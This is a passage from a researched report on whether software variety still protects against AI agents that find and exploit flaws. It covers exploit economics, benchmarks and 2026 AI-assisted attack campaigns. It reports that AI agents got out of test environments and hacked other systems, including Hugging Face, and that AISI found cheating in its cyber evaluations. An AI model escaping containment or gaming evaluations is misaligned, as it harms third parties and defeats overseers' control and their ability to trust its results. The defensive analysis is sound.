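Almeida and colleagues also raised the models' temperature, which makes their output more random. Pairs of model-written programs then shared fewer failures, but fewer of the programs worked at all. For *Factovisors*, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest.

Some of the largest improvements in the study are misleading. On one problem, pairing human programs with those of weaker models run on a user's own hardware gave an improvement of more than 2.9 million times, but almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program. The problems are also small puzzles that have been online for years. The results are good evidence that people and models make different mistakes, but weak evidence about large programs under attack.

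### Rewriting a working system

Vogel and colleagues worked with more realistic software. Some services run on several servers that must agree on each step, so the service keeps working if one server fails or an attacker takes it over. Four servers can typically tolerate one that an attacker controls. If all four run the same code, one exploit can take over all of them, and the protection fails.

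PatchyBFT gives a language model one function at a time from such a system and prompts it to write a different function that does the same job. Each new version must compile, pass the existing tests, differ enough from the original in both source code and machine code, and work on a server running alongside three unmodified servers. A final test runs four fully rewritten servers together and crashes their leader.

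Vogel and colleagues tried this on three systems written in the language Rust, generating 4,945 new functions. About 6.5% of the functions from freely available models passed every check before the final one, compared with 19.4% of those from the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The functions that passed were enough to replace up to 65% of a system's code, at less than ten cents per successful function. The final tests found faults in seven functions that had passed the earlier checks. With those removed, four rewritten servers handled about 3.3 billion requests in 24 hours without a fault and with almost no loss of speed.

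Rewriting sometimes removed flaws too. In a separate trial on three functions with known flaws, the models fixed all three without any hint about what was wrong, although their instructions did tell them to correct any bug they noticed. A model also noticed that the system miscalculated how many matching replies it should wait for, but left this flaw in place because fixing it would have changed how the function connected to the rest of the program, which the rules did not allow. A flaw like that would remain in every variant.

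Vogel and colleagues did not show that the variants fail independently. The models always start from the original code, so they can copy its mistakes into the variants. Functions written from a description alone did not fit the rest of the system. No one tried to attack the variants. Instead, Vogel and colleagues calculated that the servers as a group would stay safe even if rewriting added faults to 10% of the critical functions, as long as at least 90% of the faults were independent and attackers could exploit only 3.7% of them.

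The 3.7% figure comes from earlier research and may be too low for AI agents. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of the 18 Firefox fixes described above, or 44%. Those fixes were all for known security flaws, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a calculation that depends on attackers rarely succeeding needs a more recent estimate.

### Flaws common to model-written code

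As models write more of the world's software, programs from unrelated companies may come to contain the same kinds of mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found at least 62% of them vulnerable. The models differed little and made broadly the same errors, probably because they had learned from much of the same public code.

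Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much flaws overlapped in programs that 12 models wrote for 224 programming problems. In about two-thirds of the pairs of flawed programs, both programs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. Combining three programs by majority vote achieved 43% of the gain that would have been possible if their failures were independent, or 27% when the same model wrote all three. No pair of models did better than the best single model.

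Programs that failed on different inputs often had the same mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, and most of the failures came from one wrong approach. An attacker who understood that approach would find most of the 34 easier to attack, even though no single input made them all fail.

It is unclear whether better models will share fewer flaws. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had less in common with the others, but they did not test the leading models of the time. Ghanem, however, cites research by Goel and colleagues suggesting that errors become more alike as models improve.

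The overlap also matters when one model checks another's code. Suppose a model used as a reviewer misses 20% of the flaws that researchers plant in a program but 60% of those that a related model writes. Its miss rate is then three times as high for the flaws it is meant to catch. Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio instead of assuming that two companies' models are independent, since both may have learned from the same code. Ghanem acknowledges that shared blind spots across writing, defending and attacking software are still a hypothesis.

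If the same model wrote booking websites for a thousand clinics, the sites would therefore vary less than their number suggests. They would not be a full monoculture, because their page addresses and database layouts would differ, and an exploit for one site would often fail on another. The easier it is for an attacker to adjust the exploit, the less these differences would protect the sites.

### Adapting an exploit to each variant

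None of these studies measured how quickly an AI agent can adapt an exploit to a new variant. The known costs do not clearly favour the defender. Vogel and colleagues assume 200 critical functions per server, so rewriting them all at just under ten cents each would cost almost $20, before testing. The defender has to rewrite every function because nobody knows which one contains the flaw, while the attacker has to adapt only one exploit, and only for the servers under attack.

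How fast an agent can adapt an exploit may matter more than the cost. Vogel and colleagues suggest regularly restarting servers with new variants. If the servers change every hour, an agent that needs six hours to adapt its exploit will finish too late to use it, while one that needs ten minutes will have fifty minutes to use it.

If the agent can obtain a copy of the variant, it can test exploits in private until one works. If the variant exists only on the defender's server, the agent has to test them on the live system, where failed attempts may cause crashes that the defender can notice. Address randomisation is harder to beat with speed, because each restart sets new addresses that nobody can predict. A faster agent gains little unless it also finds a flaw that reveals them.

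If the flaw is a logic error, such as the missing check on who may read a patient's file, the agent may not need to adapt its attack, because the same request will work on every variant that still contains the error. Rewriting the program protects the clinic from that attack only if it adds the missing check.

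## Whether rarity protects software

Even if an AI agent can adapt an exploit to any program, there may be no reason to attack a program with few users. Critics of variety accept that this lack of incentive used to protect rare programs, but they argue that it did so only because skilled attackers were scarce.

### When an attack pays

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe a criminal's choice of target with a simple model:

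value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit

The attack breaks even when the value is zero. If every user becomes a victim, a product is worth attacking once it has this many users:

break-even users = cost of the exploit ÷ profit per victim

With a $10,000 exploit and a profit of $2 per victim, the product needs 5,000 users.

Rare software usually costs less to attack than popular software, but often not so much less that the attack is profitable. An attacker must learn how a program works before finding flaws in it, and this takes much the same effort whether the program has a thousand users or a million. Carlini and colleagues expect an exploit for a product with 10,000 users to cost much less than one for a product with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less. If the popular product's exploit costs $1 million, the rare one's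 costs $50,000, and the attacker makes $2 from each user, attacking the popular product earns a profit of $19 million and attacking the rare one loses $30,000.

Most of the cost of an exploit used to be skilled labour. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a RAND study in which developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, assume that an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour. At those rates, 22 eight-hour days cost $17,600 to $44,000, and an attacker earning $2 per user would need a product with 8,800 to 22,000 users to recover that cost.

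In the model, criminals leave a product alone because attacking it would lose money. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, attacking hospitals would have been profitable, but less so than attacking Chrome. If Ptacek is right, some rare products were always profitable targets, and they lose their protection as soon as skilled work stops being scarce, even if exploits stay fairly expensive.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes firms that run old software with few security staff, perhaps because they judged that attackers would not bother to attack them.

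### What happens when exploits get cheaper

When exploits become cheaper, less popular products become worth attacking. In an illustrative market, the most popular product has 1,000,000 users, the second has 500,000, the third has about 333,000, and the r-th has 1,000,000/r. If each victim yields $2, the r-th product is worth $2,000,000/r to an attacker. It is therefore worth attacking if r is no more than $2,000,000 divided by the cost of an exploit.

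| | $10,000 per exploit | $100 per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Users needed to break even | 5,000 | 50 |
| Products worth attacking | 200 | 20,000 |
| Total users of those products | 5.9 million | 10.5 million |
| Total spent on exploits | $2 million | $2 million |
| Attackers' profit | $9.8 million | $19.0 million |

The number of targeted products rises a hundredfold, but the sum of their users rises only to about 1.8 times its previous level. (Someone who uses three of the products counts as three users.) The 19,800 newly targeted products average about 230 users each, and the original 200 still have more than half of the total.

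Whether this makes varied software disproportionately exposed depends on the measure. If every attack works, there are 100 times as many successful attacks, and 99% of them hit products that attackers used to ignore. The number of victims rises by about 80%, and so does the total loss if every victim loses the same amount. If people lose more when many systems fail together, as in the example of the hundred clinics, the total loss rises by less, because the new attacks are small and the largest attack still hits a million users.

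The result also depends on how quickly popularity falls with rank. If product r had 1,000,000/r² users, the number of products worth attacking would rise from 14 to 141, but the number of victims would rise by only 4%. Victims would increase more in a market with more medium-sized products.

In this model, rare software loses its advantage when exploits are cheap, but it does not become riskier than common software. At $100 per exploit, attackers target both a product with 100 users and one with a million. Rare software is the worse choice only if it is also easier to break or slower to repair.

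The total number of victims understates the risk to an organisation with many rare products. Suppose a clinic uses 30 products, five from the 200 most widely used and 25 from the next 19,800. If the cost of an attack falls enough to make the rarer products worth attacking, the clinic's number of likely targets rises from five to 30. An attacker who can already get in through one of the five gains little from the rest, but a clinic that has secured those five now has 25 more to protect.

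### Two hundred browser extensions

In 2025 Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could find flaws in software that few people use. They chose 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users and less than 500 kilobytes of code. They gave the code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reported vulnerabilities in 54 of the extensions. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of high severity and 16 of medium severity.

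One of the extensions fetched its settings from a web address whose registration had expired. Anyone could have bought the address and sent the extension new instructions.

The whole run cost $270, or about $14 for each confirmed flaw and $90 for each serious one. But the model of the time could not build and test the exploits, so an attacker would have had to pay people to do this and weed out the 35 false reports. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks were probably not yet profitable. They noted that companies with millions of users paid researchers an average of only $501 for reporting a flaw of the same general kind.

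This is only moderate evidence that rare software has more flaws, because the experiment had no comparison group of popular extensions. Tests of a newer model on well-examined software give a rough comparison. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found several dozen flaws for just under $20,000. Pesoli and colleagues took "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48 and put the cost at no more than $417 to $833 per flaw, about 30 to 60 times the figure for the extensions.

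The models, their prices and the kinds of flaw differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide. It fits the premise that people have already removed the easy flaws from well-examined programs. But examination can miss flaws for decades, since one of the OpenBSD flaws was 27 years old.

A flaw in popular software can still cost an attacker less per user to find. A serious flaw in an extension with fewer than 1,000 users costs $90 to find, or at least nine cents per user. The same researchers spent about $10,000 searching FFmpeg, a component that nearly every major video service relies on. That search costs less than nine cents per user if more than about 110,000 people depend on FFmpeg. However, a flaw in FFmpeg may be much harder to exploit.

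### What newer models have changed

Newer models can do the work that people still had to do when using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits without help, some of them overnight for engineers with no security training.

Even a small, cheap model can now produce exploits for little-examined packages. In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5-mini on 260 npm packages released or updated in December 2025. They chose the packages because a simple search found risky patterns in their code, so the results are weak evidence about the average package. The agent reported flaws in 112 packages and produced apparently working exploits for 84. After checking by hand, the researchers accepted 36. Three older tools that do not use language models produced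 two between them.

The agent cost an average of about nine cents per package on a separate set of packages with known flaws. At that rate, running it on the 260 packages would have cost about $22, or roughly 60 cents per accepted exploit, not counting the time people spent checking. The true figure was probably higher because the newer packages tended to be larger. Many programs may use a faulty package without exposing the flaw to attackers, as with the PostCSS flaw.

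Ni and colleagues also provide better evidence of neglect than the browser extensions do. They obtained a private collection of packages that had known flaws but no CVE, in some cases because few people downloaded them. Their agent wrote valid exploits for 244 of the 259 they sampled. A defender who relies on the CVE catalogue would miss all of these flaws.

Keeping the strongest models private does not keep the cost of attacks high for long. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK*, a review of the published evidence, that models anyone can download could find and confirm flaws unaided about 10 to 14 months after the first AI system did so with the same accuracy.

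### A test with real prices

The value of a flaw is hard to estimate in ordinary software but easier in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency without human involvement. A flaw in one is worth roughly what a thief could take. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated copy of the blockchain.

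| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of examining one contract | $1.22 |
| Cost of examining all 2,849 | $3,476 |
| Contracts successfully exploited | 2 |
| Simulated takings | $3,694 |
| Average profit per exploit | $109 |

The attack made a profit, but only just. Had each examination cost $1.30 instead of $1.22, the profit would have vanished.

Nearly all the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. This weakens the 2025 model's claim that an AI's mistakes are a minor expense because a 10% failure rate reduces the value of an attack by only 10%. Here more than 99.9% of the runs earned nothing. The OpenBSD search had the same problem. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed, so an attacker's cost per exploit must include the failed runs.

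Obscurity did not protect either of the two contracts. An anonymous volunteer independently rescued the money at risk in one of them. Four days after the agent found the flaw in the other, a thief took about $1,000 from it. But Xiao and colleagues had already excluded contracts with less than $1,000 in available funds, which removed 88% of those that had passed the earlier filters. A real attacker would probably also skip contracts holding little money, so having little to steal may protect a program better than having few users.

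### Costs beyond the exploit

A criminal with a working exploit still has to find the product's users, reach their machines and turn access into money. AI may not make these steps easier as quickly as it makes exploits easier to develop.

Suppose that finding a product's users in the illustrative market costs $1,000, however many there are. When the price of an exploit falls from $10,000 to $100, the total cost per product falls only from $11,000 to $1,100. The number of products worth attacking rises tenfold, from 181 to 1,818, instead of a hundredfold, and the number of victims rises by 40% instead of 80%.

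Costs per victim matter even more. The $2 in the example is what the attacker keeps from each victim after paying to deliver the exploit and collect the money. If those costs rise by $1.50 per victim, only 50 cents remains, and a $100 exploit needs 200 users instead of 50. If they rise by $2, no product is worth attacking, even if exploits are free.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explains why rare victims are hard to attack profitably. Say that each attempt on an unsuitable target costs C, each success brings a net gain of G, and a share d of the population are suitable targets. Attacking everyone pays only if

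d > C ÷ (G + C)

If 1% of people are suitable targets, attacking everyone is profitable only if each success brings in more than 99 times the cost of a failure. If a success brings in $2 and each attempt costs one cent, the attacker breaks even when about one machine in 200 runs the vulnerable product. If only one in 10,000 runs it, an attacker who tries every machine spends about $100 for every $2 gained.

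The attacker can do better by trying only the most promising targets, but as suitable targets get rarer, this strategy misses most of them. In Herley's model, making victims ten times rarer can reduce the number the attacker finds by a factor of a thousand. Rarity also makes it harder to learn how to recognise victims, because that takes experience with many of them.

The difficulty of finding a rare product's users is probably the best objection to the idea that attackers will pursue every such product, but it is weaker for programs that answer requests from the internet. Attackers can look for those programs with an automated scan, as they did for systems with the Log4Shell vulnerability. Such a scan won't reveal a rare program that runs only on office computers. A clinic's booking website is therefore easier to find than the software for its ultrasound machine.

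AI can also raise the profit per victim. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs used to cost far more than the value of the few accounts it would open. A language model can do this kind of research cheaply. Carlini and colleagues showed that a model could search a victim's emails and photographs for private information worth more to a blackmailer than a standard ransom. If this raised the profit per victim from $2 to $20, a $100 exploit would pay for itself with five users.

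*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype in which a language model ran an extortion attack from start to finish for about $0.70 in computing. At that price, attacking victims too small to interest a criminal gang could become profitable. But the criminal still has to persuade the victim to pay, then move the money and avoid arrest. Gangs in 2025 still preferred prominent targets, with average payments above $2 million.

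### Why popular software still attracts attackers

Cheaper exploits also make popular software more profitable to attack. According to Pesoli and colleagues, one broker offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a way into an iPhone and up to $3 million for a way into Chrome. Vauda uses prices like these to argue that AI has widened the gap between cost and reward most for popular software.

In the illustrative market, a $100 exploit for the most popular product brings in $2 million, while one for the 10,000th most popular brings in $200. An attacker with only $20,000 to spend would still choose the 200 most popular products. Attackers turn to rare products when they have money left over, or when the popular ones become harder to break. They don't need much money to do this, since attacking all 20,000 products costs $2 million in total.

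Many known flaws also go unused. Pesoli and colleagues cite the security company VulnCheck, which tracked more than 14,000 exploits for vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. By the end of that year, only about 1% of the 2025 vulnerabilities had confirmed attacks. Some of the exploits were AI-generated code of doubtful quality, and attacks on rare software are less likely to be noticed. Still, the gap is so large that a shortage of exploits can't be the only limit on attacks.

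Attackers often have a cheaper way in than finding a new flaw. According to Verizon's figures for 2025, 20% of breaches began with exploited vulnerabilities and 22% with stolen or misused credentials. A criminal who can buy a clinic's password does not need to find a flaw in its records system, however cheap that would be. Building an exploit from a published fix can also be inexpensive, costing about $2,000 for Windows according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

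There is no clear sign yet that criminals have shifted to attacking rarely used software. Lbath and colleagues found confirmed cases of attackers using AI agents, but no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to these agents.

### Attackers who are not after money

The model leaves out governments, which may want secrets or disruption instead of profit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares criminal attackers with governments. A criminal has reason to avoid a system that a whole industry shares, because it is well defended and attacking it would bring a strong police response. Smaller, weaker targets are safer for the criminal to attack. A government preparing to disrupt an economy cares much less about cost, so it would choose the shared system.

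Past attacks are a poor guide to the worst case because most were carried out by criminals, who had good reasons not to cause a collapse. An organisation that fears criminals may need to worry most about its neglected products, while a government planning for war should worry more about the monoculture.

A government that wants one organisation's secrets will attack whatever software that organisation runs, because the number of other users makes no difference to the value of the secrets.

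### Few users or one valuable user

The number of users can be a misleading guide to an exploit's value, even for ordinary criminals. If only 40 clinics use a records system and an attack brings in an average of $5,000 per clinic, counting those that refuse to pay, an exploit is worth $200,000. That would have covered the cost of a human expert long before AI agents existed. An exploit for a browser extension with 40 users might be worth $80.

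Custom software has a single owner, so it is worth attacking whenever a thief can take more from that owner than the attack costs. A bank's payment program might be worth $1 million to a thief, which made it a sensible target even when people had to write the exploits. A family's meal planner is worth less than $100. Cheaper exploits make the most difference to owners in between, such as a shop whose ordering system would yield $5,000. Attacking the shop loses $5,000 if an exploit costs $10,000, but makes $4,900 if it costs $100.

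Custom software, like a variant that exists only on the defender's server, may force attackers to experiment where the owner can notice. A little-used product lacks this protection. Ptacek thinks keeping source code secret is now a flimsy defence because agents can work directly from the finished program, but they still need a copy of it.

This protection helps only if the owner is watching. A bank probably has staff who would investigate a series of strange requests, while a small shop probably does not. The shop's program may also contain public packages, which an attacker can study in private.

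AI may greatly increase the amount of custom software. CSO describes "instant software", which an AI writes for one person, who may delete it after use. An attacker would have to find and break such a program before it disappeared, and would reach only one victim. But if one model makes the same mistake in thousands of these programs, the attacker can search for the mistake instead of any particular program. Whether the attack is worthwhile then depends on how many programs contain the mistake, even if each has only one user.

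## What AI agents have done against varied software

Cheap exploits make rare software worth attacking only if agents can write them for programs that few people discuss. Language models learn from public text and code, and far more has been published about Chrome than about a clinic's door controller. If agents are much better at attacking popular software than rare software, rarity still gives some protection.

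### Exploits for 898 known flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 real vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. Of these, 520 came from 161 ordinary programs and libraries, mostly written in C or C++. Another 185 came from V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and 193 came from the kernel, or core, of Linux. For each vulnerability, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent had two hours to write an exploit, with the usual defences turned off.

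| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (21%) | 38 (21%) | 12 (6%) | 157 (17%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (14%) | 27 (15%) | 22 (11%) | 120 (13%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7%) | 15 (8%) | 1 (0.5%) | 54 (6%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (1%) | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) |

None of the other three models succeeded more than 15 times. The two best models did about as well on 161 assorted programs as on V8, so having to switch between projects did not obviously hold them back. But the main results are not broken down by project or language, and most of the programs are widely used. The results provide little evidence about less common software and none about Windows or phones.

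The kernel was harder to exploit, partly because changing its version or settings can alter it so much that each build needs its own exploit. Running a mix of versions can therefore sometimes stop one exploit from working everywhere.

Mythos Preview took control of another 69 targets, and GPT-5.5 another 90, through a different flaw from the one they were given. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. Sometimes it decided that the original was unusable and searched the rest of the program.

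GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per attempt, or about $259 per success, counting failed attempts. GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, cost $6.39 per attempt but succeeded so rarely that each success cost about $1,435. These figures exclude the cost of finding the flaw.

Wang and colleagues then turned on standard defences and repeated the tasks that the agents had solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. For ordinary programs, the defences were address randomisation and a check for overwritten memory, which together stopped 82 of Mythos Preview's 107 exploits. Automatically varying each copy of a program therefore still seems to work fairly well against agents. In V8, however, 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 exploits survived. One reason may be that V8 is so well studied, since the agents got past its defences with known techniques.

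### From browsers to smart contracts

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on ExploitGym and two other tests in May 2026. One was *ExploitBench* (2026), which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built from 41 flaws in V8. It scores 16 abilities, from triggering a flaw to taking over the whole V8 process. Every model could trigger the flaws, but Mythos Preview took full control in 21 cases, and no other model did so in the standard set-up. Because every flaw is in V8, the test measures depth of skill rather than the range of software a model can attack.

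The other test used 12 smart contracts that thieves had exploited since the start of 2026. Mythos Preview, allowed eight tries at each, exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. Smart contracts have little in common with a browser, so this is good evidence that one model's skill carries over to very different software. It is weaker evidence about how often an agent would succeed against a random contract, because every contract in the set had a flaw that had already been exploited. In the larger test by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5 exploited only two of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws.

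### Finding flaws in less familiar code

Forescout, a company that sells security products, tested eight models on OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Many routers contain OpenNDS, but it is much less well known than Chrome or Linux. Forescout took an old version with known flaws, removed several of the easier ones, and asked each model five times to find a flaw that would let an attacker run commands remotely.

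Five of the 40 runs succeeded, three of them by Claude Opus 4.6. In 28 runs, the model reported flaws that did not exist or that nobody could exploit, and in the other seven it missed the actual flaws.

All eight models had already passed two simpler exercises in finding flaws. Only Kimi K2.5 and Opus 4.6 had also written working exploits in both exploit exercises, yet all five of Kimi K2.5's reports on OpenNDS were false. Skill on small exercises is therefore a poor guide to skill on a whole program. However, OpenNDS is also much larger than the exercises, so the test cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of size.

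In one run, Opus 4.6 found a flaw that Forescout's own researchers had missed. Standard scanning tools missed it too, because they could not follow data between the program's C code and its Bash scripts. A model that can read all of a program's languages is more likely to find some flaws that mixing languages used to hide from automatic tools.

None of these tests compares the same agent's results on popular and rare programs of similar size and quality, so the size of any advantage for rare software is unknown. Rarity does not reliably protect software, though, since OpenAI's agents broke into RubyDoc.info during the RubyGems campaign.

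### Attacks on whole networks

An attacker who breaks into one machine usually has to get through several others, which may run different software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on this in simulated company networks. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to reach a goal without help. One network, "The Last Ones", has around 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, according to The Decoder.

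A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. A mixture of machines therefore does not stop the best agents, but whole-network scores don't show which programs slowed them down.

Some of these scores may overstate the models' abilities. AISI has found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber skills, so an agent may sometimes reach the goal by a shortcut that a real network would not offer. But results from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 probably understate what agents could do by late 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since produced newer models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

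### Criminal attacks on shared flaws

AI agents ran much of a six-hour operation that Google's threat researchers described in September 2026. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) attributes it to criminals seeking money. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that a person first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of prepared instructions. The agents scanned for vulnerabilities, fixed problems as they arose and changed internet addresses without help, ITPro reports. They collected thousands of passwords and keys belonging to other organisations.

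That number does not show how many kinds of software the agents faced, since one kind of mistake can expose thousands of keys. The case is therefore better evidence of the agents' speed than of their ability to attack varied software.

In the React2Shell case, every victim had the same flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (Bill and Jones, 2026) describes malware that reached a decoy server belonging to the security company Darktrace. The malware tried one internet address after another and, where it found the flaw, installed a program that mined cryptocurrency. It had infected 91 machines and earned the attacker about £5.

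Bill and Jones think a language model wrote the malware, because its comments were unusually thorough and an AI-text detector flagged it, though neither is proof. The malware was an ordinary program, not an agent, so it could not have adapted to a website built with different software.

Criminals have also used AI to find a new flaw, again in popular software. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, the flaw was a logic error that let an attacker get past the second step of a login in a popular open-source administration tool. Google may have prevented the mass attack the criminals had planned.

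By November, Google had found what it believes was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers named "exploit_agent". It watches widely used programs for fixes, works out which flaw each fix removes, and writes and uses an exploit for that flaw. People still had to set up the system and pay for the models. Stolen data on the attackers' server suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

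These cases show that attackers with capable agents still had reasons to prefer a monoculture. But popular software is also more profitable to attack, so this is not evidence that agents would fail against rare programs.

### Attacks on many kinds of organisation

Other campaigns in late 2026 hit a much wider range of victims. *8,2 млн записей, 90 организаций, 1 бывший пентестер* (Antipov, 2026) links one former penetration tester (someone who tests defences by attacking them) to 90 organisations and 8.2 million records. The targets included hospitals, universities and golf clubs.

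Many of the autumn attacks used ARTEX, a Chinese AI tool made for penetration testing. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that one attacker used it alongside Claude to steal data from South Korean financial firms. *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that investigators also found ARTEX on servers that targeted Japanese companies, eight of which disclosed breaches. By November, researchers could see more than 1,400 copies exposed online, though not all belonged to criminals (TechRadar, *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*).

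The security company TrendAI found the servers behind three more campaigns against Japan. AI's role varied widely from campaign to campaign. The table is based on The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

| What AI did | What people did | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 44 agents shared the work, from the first scan to the final report | Little of the routine work | At least 19 organisations, most of them in Japan |
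| Helped with planning and writing tools | Led the attack | AI services, and a map server that still had its default password |
| Wrote tools and scripts | Ran at least six campaigns | Devices from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha, and WebLogic servers |

The third attacker handled products from at least five suppliers by using published flaws, management functions and passwords left in settings files. The attacker was experienced and needed only help with writing code, not an autonomous agent, to handle the variety.

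TrendAI's researchers concluded that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". European government agencies describe much the same thing in The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Switzerland confirmed five attacks by AI agents in November 2026, four of which succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. The Swiss agency says attackers often use such agents to look for known but unpatched flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and the weaknesses it lists are passwords left in public code, missing logins and badly configured systems.

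An agent that finds a default password does not need an exploit, and a default password is as useful on a rare product as on a common one. Birman and Schneider thought a monoculture would resist such configuration attacks better than a varied system would. Agents that quickly try every way into a system therefore make variety within it more dangerous, even if they are no better than people at breaking unfamiliar software.

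Custom procedures may not offer much protection. India's cybersecurity agency has warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse firms' own business processes to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that attackers entered customers' systems through flaws in third-party software in 44.5% of cases in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. Weak or missing passwords accounted for 27.2%. Most of the software flaws already had a CVE, so the attackers rarely needed to discover new ones.

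Some attacks by AI agents have had no criminal behind them. In 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Otto notes that an OpenAI agent broke into one of these, the development platform Hugging Face.

### Does finding flaws need the best models?

Niels Provos, who has run security at Stripe, wrote the OpenBSD code that contained the 27-year-old flaw found by Mythos Preview. In *The day after the zero-days* (2026), he argues that finding such flaws depends less on having the best model than on organising its work.

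His own system, IronCurtain, uses an ordinary program to move models through fixed stages, such as forming a theory about a flaw, building a test and checking the result. Each stage starts with a fresh session and written notes from the earlier ones. The stage must end in one of a fixed set of verdicts, so a model can't abandon the search by declaring that the code looks fine. Using this system, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and the freely available GLM 5.1 all rediscovered his old mistake. An audit costs from tens of dollars to the low hundreds.

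Rediscovering a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, because the person designing the search knows there is something to find. But Resilient Cyber, summarising an interview with Provos, reports that his system also found new zero-days using a freely available model. A weaker model given only a simple prompt can report a nonexistent flaw and stop, which would help explain Forescout's results.

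Provos's argument is weaker for exploits. In ExploitGym, GLM-5.1 built four exploits, while Mythos Preview built 157. Better organisation might narrow that gap, but Provos's results don't show that it would close it. The gap also narrows with time. AISI found that two recent freely available models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

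Attackers have already succeeded without using the strongest models. The main model behind ARTEX in the South Korean attacks was DeepSeek v4.1-flash, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026).

Provos also thinks that finding many new flaws matters less than people fear, because companies already have more known flaws than they can fix. This is convincing for the clinic's older printer, because if its original firmware has ten public flaws, an eleventh hardly helps an attacker. It is less convincing for an organisation that patches promptly, or for a rare product with no known flaws because nobody has looked. New flaws do seem to matter to attackers. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The figures do not show how many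 of these AI found.

Provos recommends controls that limit what an attacker can do after finding any flaw, rather than racing to patch. One such control blocks servers from contacting any internet address outside a short approved list. Most Log4Shell attacks made the victim's server download more code, which this control prevents, so Stripe, which had it in place, could patch Log4j on its own schedule. By his own count, three such controls would have hindered about 65% of the publicly disclosed breaches he examined.

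A rule about outgoing connections works the same way for one program or fifty, so it reduces the drawbacks of variety without reducing the variety itself. But it does not help if the flaw directly exposes the data, as the missing check in the clinic's records system does.

### Laboratory tests and defended networks

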